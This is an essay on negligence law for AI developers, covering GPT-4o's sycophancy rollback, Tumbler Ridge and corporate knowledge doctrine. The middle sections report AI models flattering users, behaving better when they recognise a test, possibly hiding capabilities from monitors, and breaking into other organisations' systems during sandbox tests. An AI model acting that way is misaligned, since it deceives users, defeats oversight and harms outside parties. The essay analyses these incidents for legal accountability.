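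Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, the benchmarks looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process. OpenAI launched the update because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

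The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the instructions it sends to the model with every conversation, which removed much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the company's two accounts.

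In that first account, OpenAI blamed itself for concentrating on short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers. It disclosed their unease only in the longer account of 2 May. Someone who read only the first account would reasonably have concluded that nobody at OpenAI noticed anything before launch. OpenAI published both accounts voluntarily, and a plaintiff would still want the testers' own notes.

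The user trial failed for much the same reason that the health-risk score looked accurate when its maker checked it against costs. OpenAI measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Adding a million users to the trial would have made the result more precise without revealing the problem.

OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy is stronger evidence of carelessness than its decision to launch despite the testers' unease. Experts who spend days with a new model will often find something odd about its tone, and a company that cancelled a launch every time would release very little. But OpenAI already knew about sycophancy and had written a rule against it, and testing for it didn't require any new science. Engineers could have given the model a series of terrible business plans and counted how often it praised them. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding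 sycophancy tests to its launch process.

A user who sued over those few days would still have to prove an injury and connect it to the update. The plaintiffs in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, JCCP 5431, make a wider claim about flattery as a feature of the product.

### What only live use reveals

Tests before release can show how a model answers a suicidal person, but not how many suicidal people will use it. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates based on ChatGPT's real traffic. In a given week, about 0.15 per cent of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy (2025) put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, so that is over a million people. About 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people fell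 into more than one group.

OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when the thing measured is rare. If 1,500 of a million users really are planning suicide, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else will flag about 2,350 people, or 0.235 per cent. If it wrongly flags two in 1,000 instead, the total rises to about 3,350, more than double the true number, even though the detector is right about 99.8 per cent of the users who are not planning suicide.

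The estimates describe ChatGPT's users and don't show that it made any of them suicidal. In any population of 800 million, many people are in distress, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it. The estimates matter to foreseeability because a company that estimates it has a million such users a week can't later claim that it never expected one to use its model. That would be true even if the actual figure were a third of the estimate.

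OpenAI also reported that its latest update had reduced the share of unsatisfactory answers in self-harm conversations by an estimated 65 per cent, but it did not give the share before or after the update. A fall from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent and a fall from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent are both reductions of 65 per cent, but the first leaves ten times as many people with an unsatisfactory answer. OpenAI must have estimated the share to calculate the reduction, so a plaintiff could ask for that estimate in discovery.

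Experts also sometimes disagree about what counts as a bad answer. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians to rate its model's responses, any two of them agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Under the customary standard, a developer could cite that disagreement in its defence, but not for responses that every clinician would reject, such as instructions for self-harm.

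Developers sometimes learn from live monitoring what they should have been testing. After this work, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models. After the sycophancy episode, it had also recognised that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier. A developer could be excused for not predicting that change but would have no excuse for missing it once it had happened.

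### Looking inside the model

Developers openly admit that they understand little of how their models work internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that people outside the field are often, and rightly, alarmed to learn that developers don't understand how their own AI systems work. A month earlier, Anthropic researchers published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which used a new method to trace the internal steps that led a model to a particular answer. They said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they explained only a small part of what the model was doing.

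A quarter was a real advance on what was possible before. But researchers who choose their own questions have an easier task than an expert witness who has to explain the one answer that preceded an injury.

The expert also cannot rely on the model's own explanation. Rane cites research showing that language models produce persuasive explanations of their decisions that don't match the real causes. A chatbot's explanation for choosing a dose would therefore be weak evidence of the actual cause.

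Later work has made interpretability more useful for some narrow questions. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers identified patterns inside the model linked to recognising that it was being tested. When they suppressed those patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some of the tests. A developer that can do this has a way to estimate how much a model's good behaviour depends on knowing it is being watched, but still can't list everything the model might do. In August 2026, Anthropic's own risk report listed as another limitation that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believed. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reports that models are becoming harder to monitor (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

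OpenAI could discover and reverse GPT-4o's flattery without understanding the model's internal workings, much as Meta's engineers could discover and reverse the effects of a change to a feed. Understanding those workings matters more for failures that no test has yet produced, particularly if a model might behave well until it has a chance to do serious damage.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

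Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered that kind of failure under misalignment in high-stakes settings. The company judged the risk to be low, up from "very low" in its previous rating, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version also led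 them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

By then Anthropic had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November, with much fuller access, and covered a different danger, AI systems speeding up AI research. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it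 plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra thinks that developers' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. A court would have the same difficulty with these claims. If a company says its risk is "low", a jury needs to know what result would have led the company to say "high".

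The METR review would be awkward for Anthropic in a negligence case even though it supported the company's conclusion. The reviewers accepted that the probability of harm (P in the Hand formula) was small, but they didn't attribute this mainly to the company's precautions. If a model is safe because it isn't very capable, its successor may not be safe. Anthropic has also had a published warning since October 2026 that its evidence was too weak.

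### Which ignorance a developer could have cured

Developers can have records of incidents they don't know about. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to have no internet connection, but someone had misconfigured them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents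 as serious.

For about seven months, Anthropic had a record of one of its models breaking into somebody else's system without knowing it. The transcript recorded what the model did, so the model's opacity wasn't the reason Anthropic missed it. Anthropic disclosed in the same risk report that a gap in one of its classifiers, programs that detect dangerous content, had gone unnoticed for 11 months. OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test is a similar case. A reasonable developer might still have missed any one of these problems, but it couldn't say that they were impossible to find.

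There are other things that even a careful developer cannot learn. No practical number of tests will reliably reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, and nobody can know before launch exactly what hundreds of millions of people will do with a product. Nobody can yet explain most individual answers from a large model, even if Abungu is right that this opacity began with the developer's own abstraction choices.

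Releasing a product with some uncertainty that testing can't remove can't always be careless, or nobody could sell a new medicine. A trial of 3,000 patients can miss a fatal side effect that strikes one in 2,000. As Judge Cason held in *Walters*, knowing that a system can make mistakes isn't enough to make a company negligent. Whether a release is negligent also depends on its benefits.

But a developer that can't find a failure can often limit how many people it reaches. The model described above passed 10,000 tests without a failure and handles 10 million conversations a day. If it fails at the highest rate consistent with those tests, a full release would produce 21,000 failures in the first week, while a release to 1 per cent of users would produce 210. If the developer properly checks all 700,000 conversations from the smaller release and finds no failures, the upper limit on failures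 at full scale falls from 3,000 a day to about 43. The other 99 per cent of users wait a week, which matters very little for a routine change to a chatbot's personality.

A developer that skipped a staged release could therefore be careless even if no test before release would have found the fault. A developer that staged the release but watched for the wrong thing could be careless too. OpenAI tried its April update on a small number of users first, but it was checking whether they liked it.

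A staged release doesn't protect against a failure that could kill thousands of people, because the first failure might happen during the trial. Clean tests aren't enough either, because no number of them can show that the chance of failure is zero. The developer needs a positive reason to believe the catastrophe won't happen, such as that the model isn't capable of causing it or that safeguards would stop it. METR relied mainly on the first reason for Anthropic's models of July 2026. That reason may no longer apply if a developer releases a much more capable model without better safeguards or better evidence, and a jury could then find the release careless without proof that another test would have revealed the danger.

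## When the knowledge of an employee, a classifier or a supplier counts as the company's

Anthropic held the transcript of its model's January break-in for months before anybody there noticed it. A company has no mind of its own, so whether Anthropic knew of the break-in during those months depends on whose knowledge the law treats as the company's. Courts worked out the rules on this for clerks, directors and bank tellers, and those rules are harder to apply to a classifier that flags a conversation, or to a supplier that knows things about a model that its customers don't.

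### Employees and their company

Lawyers call the basic rule imputation. Under section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a company has notice of a fact if an employee or other agent knows it or has reason to know it, and the fact matters to that person's job. When the hospital's safety officer reads the report on older heart patients, the hospital has notice of what is in it, even if the officer tells nobody. What a hospital cook learns by overhearing two doctors discuss the report probably doesn't count as the hospital's knowledge, because it doesn't matter to the cook's job.

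Older courts gave companies more protection. In *Fairfield Savings Bank v. Chase* (Maine, 1881), Judge Peters held that what a bank director learned outside the bank's business was not notice to the bank. Under the modern Restatement, where someone learned a fact matters less than whether it is relevant to their work. If an engineer who maintains the pharmacy chain's chatbot reads at home that the underlying model mixes up people's weights, the chain probably has notice. The chain does not have notice if the engineer learned this at a previous employer and has a duty to keep it confidential.

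Imputation becomes controversial when no single employee knows enough. Suppose one of the chain's engineers knows that the chatbot carries details from one part of a conversation into another. A customer-service manager knows that parents ask about children's doses late in long chats, and a pharmacist knows what three times the proper dose of acetaminophen does to a toddler's liver. Together they know of a serious danger, but none of them alone has reason to worry.

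### Adding up what different employees know

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (Bownes, 1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what a bank's employees knew. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing one teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000. The law required the bank to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, but the bank didn't report these. The jury acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers but convicted the bank. The trial judge had told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew from their work, so if one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved this instruction because companies divide knowledge among their staff, and it didn't want them to escape liability by doing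 so.

The D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected a similar jury instruction in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The government said that the company had sought payment while knowingly breaking contract terms on conflicts of interest, and it won a verdict of $6.49 million, according to Gibson Dunn (2011), the company's law firm. The government had sued under the False Claims Act, which requires actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. The court threw out the judgment because the instruction let the government prove one of these by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge", a phrase that Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010) quotes.

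The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. In the bank's case, prosecutors also had to prove that the bank acted wilfully, so its employees' combined knowledge was only part of their case. In the later case, combined knowledge could have been enough on its own to establish the guilty state of mind.

The D.C. Circuit's objection has much less force in negligence, which doesn't require a guilty state of mind. A comment to section 5.03 treats an organisation as having its employees' collective knowledge, however it arranges its internal communications, as long as each piece of knowledge matters to the job of the employee who has it. But the girl's family hardly needs that rule. They can argue that any reasonable pharmacy chain would have had an engineer and a pharmacist talk for an afternoon before launching a chatbot about medicines. If the jury agrees, it can find that the chain should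 have known of the danger without treating the chain as if it did know.

That is also a fairer way to put the question, because a company with 50,000 employees would "know" almost anything if courts added up everything its employees know. Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, proposes judging what a company knows by how well it manages information and by what similar companies would have concluded from the same information. He is writing about criminal law, but the test is close to what a negligence jury already does.

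The D.C. Circuit's reasoning matters more for punitive damages. California requires knowing disregard by an officer, director or managing agent, and combining what three employees knew doesn't meet that requirement if each knew only a piece that was harmless on its own.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother, then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account because of what she wrote there. Families, survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing the company for negligence in a federal court in California.

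OpenAI accepts much of the story. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, its vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Staff then reviewed it to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the same account today, having loosened its criteria because a user planning violence may not discuss the target, means and timing with a chatbot. After the police released the attacker's name, the company found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed.

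The parties dispute how OpenAI decided not to tell the police. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police. They say that the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, ratified the decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. The quoted parts of Kwon's statement do not address whether any investigator recommended telling the police.

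Reviewing flagged accounts was the reviewers' job, so OpenAI had actual knowledge of whatever they read, without any need to combine what different employees knew. That does not mean it knew Van Rootselaar would attack a school. A jury would have to decide, without hindsight from the February 2026 attack, what a reasonable reviewer would have inferred from those conversations in June 2025. That question becomes much easier if the plaintiffs can prove their allegation about the investigators, since trained people inside the company would have drawn the inference at the time. Proving it would also help them claim punitive damages, because it would show that the warning reached senior managers.

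OpenAI did not know about the second account, so the question is whether it had constructive knowledge of it. The company had banned the user over violence and knew that banned users sometimes return, which is why it had a system to catch them. The plaintiffs would need to show that a reasonable company's system would have caught this user.

Courts have decided very little so far. In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all of the attacker's chat logs secret because the company had not given specific, compelling reasons, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She ordered the logs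 released on 8 December, except for passages about explosives and other weapons. Her order does not address whether OpenAI was negligent, but the logs will let outsiders compare what the reviewers could have read with the company's account of it.

### Knowing about a user and knowing about a model

The suits complain that OpenAI knew something about Van Rootselaar and failed to tell the police, and also that ChatGPT responded to her badly. These two complaints need different evidence. According to Corley, a central issue is how the chatbot responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues".

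On the first complaint, knowledge isn't enough to create a duty. Negligence law generally doesn't require people to protect a stranger from a third person, even if they clearly foresee the danger, unless they have a special relationship with the stranger or the third person. California's best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, nobody warned her, and he killed her. The state's Supreme Court held that the relationship between therapist and patient was enough to create a duty to protect her.

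The plaintiffs can argue that a company that reads dangerous conversations, and employs people to decide which ones the police should see, has taken on a similar role. OpenAI can reply that it treats no patients, and that a duty to report would expose many harmless users to the police. The plaintiffs' best answer is that the duty need only cover conversations OpenAI's staff have already read. But having a referral policy doesn't automatically create a legal duty to follow it, let alone a duty to improve it. If the cases move to British Columbia, judges there would have to decide the point with little help from legislators. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, notes that restricting access to chatbots wouldn't settle what AI companies must do when their systems detect alarming behaviour.

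The second complaint avoids most of this difficulty because it concerns what OpenAI's own product did. For that complaint, the company's knowledge of one user matters less than its knowledge of the model. The plaintiffs would want to know whether ChatGPT tended to encourage users who described violent fantasies, and whether OpenAI had tested for that.

One transcript can be evidence about both the user and the model. The reviewers who read Van Rootselaar's messages in June 2025 could presumably see ChatGPT's replies as well. If a reply was plainly wrong, OpenAI had notice of a fault in its model, whatever it thought of the user. One bad reply might be an oddity, but if reviewers had seen similar bad replies in 50 flagged accounts, the company would have found a pattern without running any tests. It would only have had to ask the reviewers, whose job was to judge users, to record what the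 model did too.

### Unread logs and automated flags

In the Tumbler Ridge case, a person looked at the conversations. More often, a company stores conversations that nobody reads, or a classifier scores them and nobody checks the results.

Imputation doesn't turn a classifier's score into the company's knowledge. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* states that a computer program can't be an agent, and treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. A smoke alarm ringing in an empty building doesn't mean that the owner knows about the fire, but an owner who arranged for nobody to hear the alarm has a poor excuse for not knowing. A score is therefore best treated as information in the company's possession, and the jury would ask whether a reasonable company would have looked at it.

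Whether an unread flag from a classifier counts as the company's knowledge depends on how many flags there are and how often they are right. Suppose 800 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A classifier catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everybody else, which makes about 80,000 false alarms. The chance that any one flag is right is roughly one in 900, so a company holding an unread flag knows something more like "one of these 900 people is planning an attack" than "this user is planning an attack".

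But reading every flag would cost about $1 million, at 15 minutes each and $50 an hour. If a death counts as a loss of $5 million, the reading is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-five chance of preventing one. With 90 real plans among the flags, a reasonable company would surely think it did. Suppose the reviewers then narrow the flags down to 900 and keep all 90 real ones. Each remaining flag has a one-in-ten chance of being right, and the company would find it much harder to justify doing nothing about it.

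An ordinary log with no flag is even weaker evidence of what the company knew. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, and a company that stores them mainly to bill its customers has little reason to search them for violence. That changes once the company has a specific reason to search and an easy way to do it. A pharmacy chain that receives three complaints about children's doses should search its logs for similar cases, and from then on a jury could fairly treat it as knowing whatever a simple search would have found.

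Old flags can also matter more after a company changes its criteria. O'Leary wrote on 26 February 2026 that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine its referral criteria "several months ago", so the looser criteria may have been in force before the shooting. If they were, OpenAI had a record of an account that met its new standard for telling the police. The plaintiffs will want to know when the criteria changed and whether anyone applied the new ones to accounts that OpenAI had already banned. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later asked the company to do roughly that for every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

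### A system's own predictions as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that after an accident, courts examine three features of the AI system as stand-ins for things the law normally looks for in people. The system's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its "predictive processing" for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. A diagram of who and what influenced the outcome would then help the court divide blame among the developer, anyone who adapted the model, the deployer and the user. They don't want to make AI a legal person.

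The part about foresight is attractive because many systems record their predictions. Suppose the hospital's scheduling agent writes in its log that delaying a heart patient may be dangerous, then delays the patient, who dies. The log proves that the system contained the information needed to prevent the death before it happened. It also suggests a simple precaution, stopping the agent and calling a surgeon whenever it predicts such a danger. If the log contains 20 earlier entries like this one, the hospital had a chance to notice them.

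The log can't show what the developer foresaw when it released the agent, and the release is usually the decision a plaintiff wants to challenge. For example, in 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and it failed to predict her path. If the car's predictions counted as Uber's foresight, they would help Uber, because the car didn't predict that it would hit a pedestrian. Yet the Board also found that Uber's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, even though any driver knows that people do that.

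Mukherjee and Chang could answer that the missing allowance belongs under safety architecture, and that their method aims to examine the human choices behind the machine. That is a fair answer, but it makes the result depend on those choices rather than on what the machine foresaw. Used alone, the test of foresight would reward a developer for building a system that predicts badly. It also suits self-driving cars, which predict where things will move, better than language models, which mainly predict text. Asking a chatbot after an injury whether the harm was foreseeable would produce a fluent answer of little value. Logged predictions are good evidence of what a company could have noticed and which precautions were practical, but poor evidence of what it foresaw.

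Singapore's Court of Appeal took nearly the opposite approach in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off its supply of market prices, and B2C2's program sold ether at about 10 bitcoins each, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake, which in Singapore's common law required B2C2 to have known of Quoine's mistake. Nobody at B2C2 was involved when the trades were made, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew between writing the program and the trades. He had set the price of 10 bitcoins as a fallback for when the program lacked market data. The majority found that he had not expected the fallback to operate only through somebody's mistake, so B2C2 won on the contract.

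That worked because B2C2's program was deterministic and always did exactly what its programmer had written. With a learned model, there may be no engineer whose thoughts about a particular output a court could examine. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. His approach is easier to apply to learned models and closer to constructive knowledge. *Quoine* is also a contract case about actual knowledge, so an American negligence court can use its method of finding the responsible human without requiring that the human knew.

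### Companies that run somebody else's model

A hospital or pharmacy chain that licenses a model usually sees only its inputs and outputs. Andrew Selbst argued in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that this creates a serious gap in negligence law. People use AI to help with decisions because it finds patterns they can't see, so they often can't tell when it is wrong. A doctor who could not have foreseen an error wasn't careless, so the patient may go uncompensated.

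Selbst is most convincing about the individual doctor. A radiologist looking at a scan that the software has wrongly marked clear may have no way to spot the mistake. But the hospital that bought the software can compare a thousand of the software's readings with later diagnoses, as the researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model did with alerts. The hospital can therefore learn how often the software fails and for whom, even if none of its doctors can spot a failure in time.

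A supplier's knowledge doesn't automatically count as the hospital's, because a supplier ordinarily sells a product or service and isn't the buyer's agent. Courts could come to see some AI vendors as agents, though. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a discrimination suit to proceed on the theory that a vendor that screened job applicants was acting as the employers' agent. The ruling concerned the vendor's own liability under employment statutes, but if other courts extended the idea to negligence, an injured person could argue that the vendor's knowledge of its software also counted as the customer's.

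Without such a rule, a deployer should be treated as knowing what its supplier told it, what the supplier published, and what it would have learned by asking the questions a reasonable customer would ask. A hospital that bought a triage model and never asked how it performed on older patients can't rely on the supplier's silence. It would have a much better defence if it had asked and the supplier had given a false answer. For high-risk systems, article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider to give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions and monitor the system.

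Some facts are the deployer's responsibility from the start. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could apply for the discount after travelling, but another page on the same website said the opposite, and Air Canada refused to pay. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

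Air Canada knew its own refund rules and could have checked the chatbot's answers against them. The tribunal didn't need to know how the chatbot worked or who had made it, and Air Canada offered no evidence on either point. Decisions by this kind of tribunal bind nobody else, and this one, over a few hundred dollars, would be a weak guide to a case in which only an expert could have recognised the error. But the principle fits deployers well, because most of them know their own field better than the developer does.

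In the pharmacy case, that gives roughly the following division.

| Fact | The developer | The pharmacy chain |
|---|---|---|
| The model confuses details in long conversations | Should know, because it can test for this across many uses | Should know if the developer disclosed it, or if realistic tests would have shown it |
| Parents ask this chatbot about children's doses | May have no way of knowing, if the chain keeps the conversations to itself | Knows, or should |
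| A dose depends on the child's weight | Should know if it sells the model for medical use | Knows |
| Three customers have complained about doses | Knows only if the chain passes the complaints on | Knows |
| One wrong answer that no reasonable test or check would have caught | Not charged with knowing | Not charged with knowing |

The first two facts together caused the girl's overdose, and the developer might know one while the chain knows the other. *Bank of New England* doesn't help her family, because it lets a court combine the knowledge of one company's employees, but not the knowledge of two separate companies. The family would have to show that one of the companies should have told the other what it knew or asked what the other knew. If the developer knew that its model confused details, it should have warned its customers. If it published a notice of the problem and nobody at the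 chain read it, the chain is at fault. And if neither company tested a long conversation, a jury could find that both should have.

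## Whether liability for knowledge discourages companies from finding out

Liability that depends on what a company knew gives the company some reason to avoid finding out. If neither the developer nor the pharmacy chain ever tests a long conversation, a plaintiff will find no record of a failed test in discovery, and a company's lawyers can work this out in advance.

The law professor Wendy Wagner made this argument about chemicals in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). Someone who blames a chemical for an illness has to prove that the chemical can cause it, which often takes years of research. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but it would be paying for evidence against itself. Wagner proposed that if a manufacturer had skipped basic safety tests, courts should make it disprove causation instead of making the victim prove it.

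The next year, the US Environmental Protection Agency looked at roughly 3,000 chemicals that American companies made or imported in the largest quantities. It found no public results from basic toxicity tests for 43 per cent of them, and a full set for only 7 per cent. The figures fit Wagner's argument but don't prove it. Tests cost money and American law rarely required them, so manufacturers had enough reason to skip them even if they weren't worried about lawsuits.

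Rane's paradox applies much the same argument to AI developers. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, worry more about companies that have already looked and are frank about what they found. "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation," they write, and they expect companies' lawyers to push for less of it. They also say AI companies will reply in court that frequent warnings show care, as OpenAI's did in *Walters*. A company that keeps its test results quiet can still fix the problems it finds, so silence is usually less dangerous than ignorance, but it prevents customers and competitors from learning from those results.

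### When a company gains by not testing

Suppose a company is about to launch a model that has a 20 per cent chance of containing a defect that would cause $50 million of harm. A $1 million test would certainly find the defect, and fixing it would cost $12 million. A company that finds the defect will fix it, because paying for the harm would cost more. Testing costs $1 million plus a one-in-five chance of spending $12 million, or $3.4 million on average. Not testing causes $10 million of harm on average, so the test is well worth running. Whether the company runs it depends on how much of that $10 million it would have to pay if it didn't test.

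| When the company is liable | Expected cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if it actually knew of the defect | Nothing | $3.4 million | No |
| If a reasonable test would have revealed the defect | $10 million | $3.4 million | Yes |
| The same, but victims can prove it only with probability q | q × $10 million | $3.4 million | Only if q is more than 0.34 |

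In general, the company tests if

q × p × H > T + p × F

where p is the chance of a defect, H is the harm, T is the cost of the test and F is the cost of the fix.

American negligence law accepts constructive knowledge, meaning what a company should have known, so a company that didn't test can still lose in court. How often it loses depends on the share of victims who can prove a claim. If only one in five can, as in the mole-app example, the company saves money by not testing.

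Companies also have reasons to test besides liability. If the defect would also cost the company $10 million in lost customers, not testing costs it another $2 million on average, and it will test whenever q is more than 0.14.

Testing is harder to encourage once a product is in use. Suppose the model has been on sale for a year and, if it has the defect, has already caused $20 million of harm. The test results would let all the earlier victims prove their claims. Testing now costs $7.4 million on average, the original $3.4 million plus a one-in-five chance of paying the earlier victims $20 million. Not testing costs q × $14 million, so the company tests only if q is more than about 0.53. This is unfortunate, because a company can learn things from a year of real conversations that no test before launch could have shown.

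The calculation also assumes that a fix exists, but a company may find a fault in a learned model that nobody knows how to remove at a reasonable price. If it leaves the model running, the test report becomes evidence for punitive damages. A company that expects to find such a fault has more to fear from testing.

### Meta's lawyers and its researchers

The main public evidence of how lawyers respond to these incentives comes from a dispute over Meta's research on teenagers. The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law. The documents Meta produced in discovery included four in which its researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers. In 2025 Meta took these back, citing attorney-client privilege, which lets clients keep legal advice confidential. Under the "crime-fraud exception," the privilege does not protect advice that furthers a crime,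 a fraud or, in the District, comparable misconduct.

Courts in Washington and California then ruled on these documents and related ones.

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2025 | D.C. Superior Court | The exception applies, so Meta must hand over the four documents |
| 5 January 2026 | D.C. Superior Court | No reconsideration |
| 12 January 2026 | Federal court, Northern California | The exception doesn't apply, but Meta must produce earlier versions of the research files |
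| 15 January 2026 | Los Angeles Superior Court | The exception doesn't apply unless someone destroyed or concealed evidence |
| 18 May 2026 | Federal court, Northern California | The exception doesn't apply to messages about a slide deck, but Meta must produce the original deck |
| 16 July 2026 | D.C. Court of Appeals | No intervention in the Superior Court's orders |
| 21 August 2026 | Federal court, Northern California | No blanket privilege for lawyers' comments on research |

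Judge Yvonne Williams described the documents, which date from November 2022 to July 2023, in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. The federal litigation over teenagers' mental health had already begun by then. In two of the documents, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government enforcers could use it. A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth described advice on a presentation for Meta's executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" their research.

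Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability. Probable cause requires only reasonable grounds for belief, which is well short of proof, and Williams said in a footnote that she wasn't deciding whether Meta had in fact acted on the advice. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025), Meta called the conversations "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and denied that anyone had deleted or destroyed research findings.

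Meta asked Judge Williams to reconsider, but she refused and gave the company a week to hand over the documents (MLex, *DC judge requires Meta to turn over clawed-back documents to AG*, 2026). She said Meta couldn't use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise what the documents said (Curley, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*, 2026).

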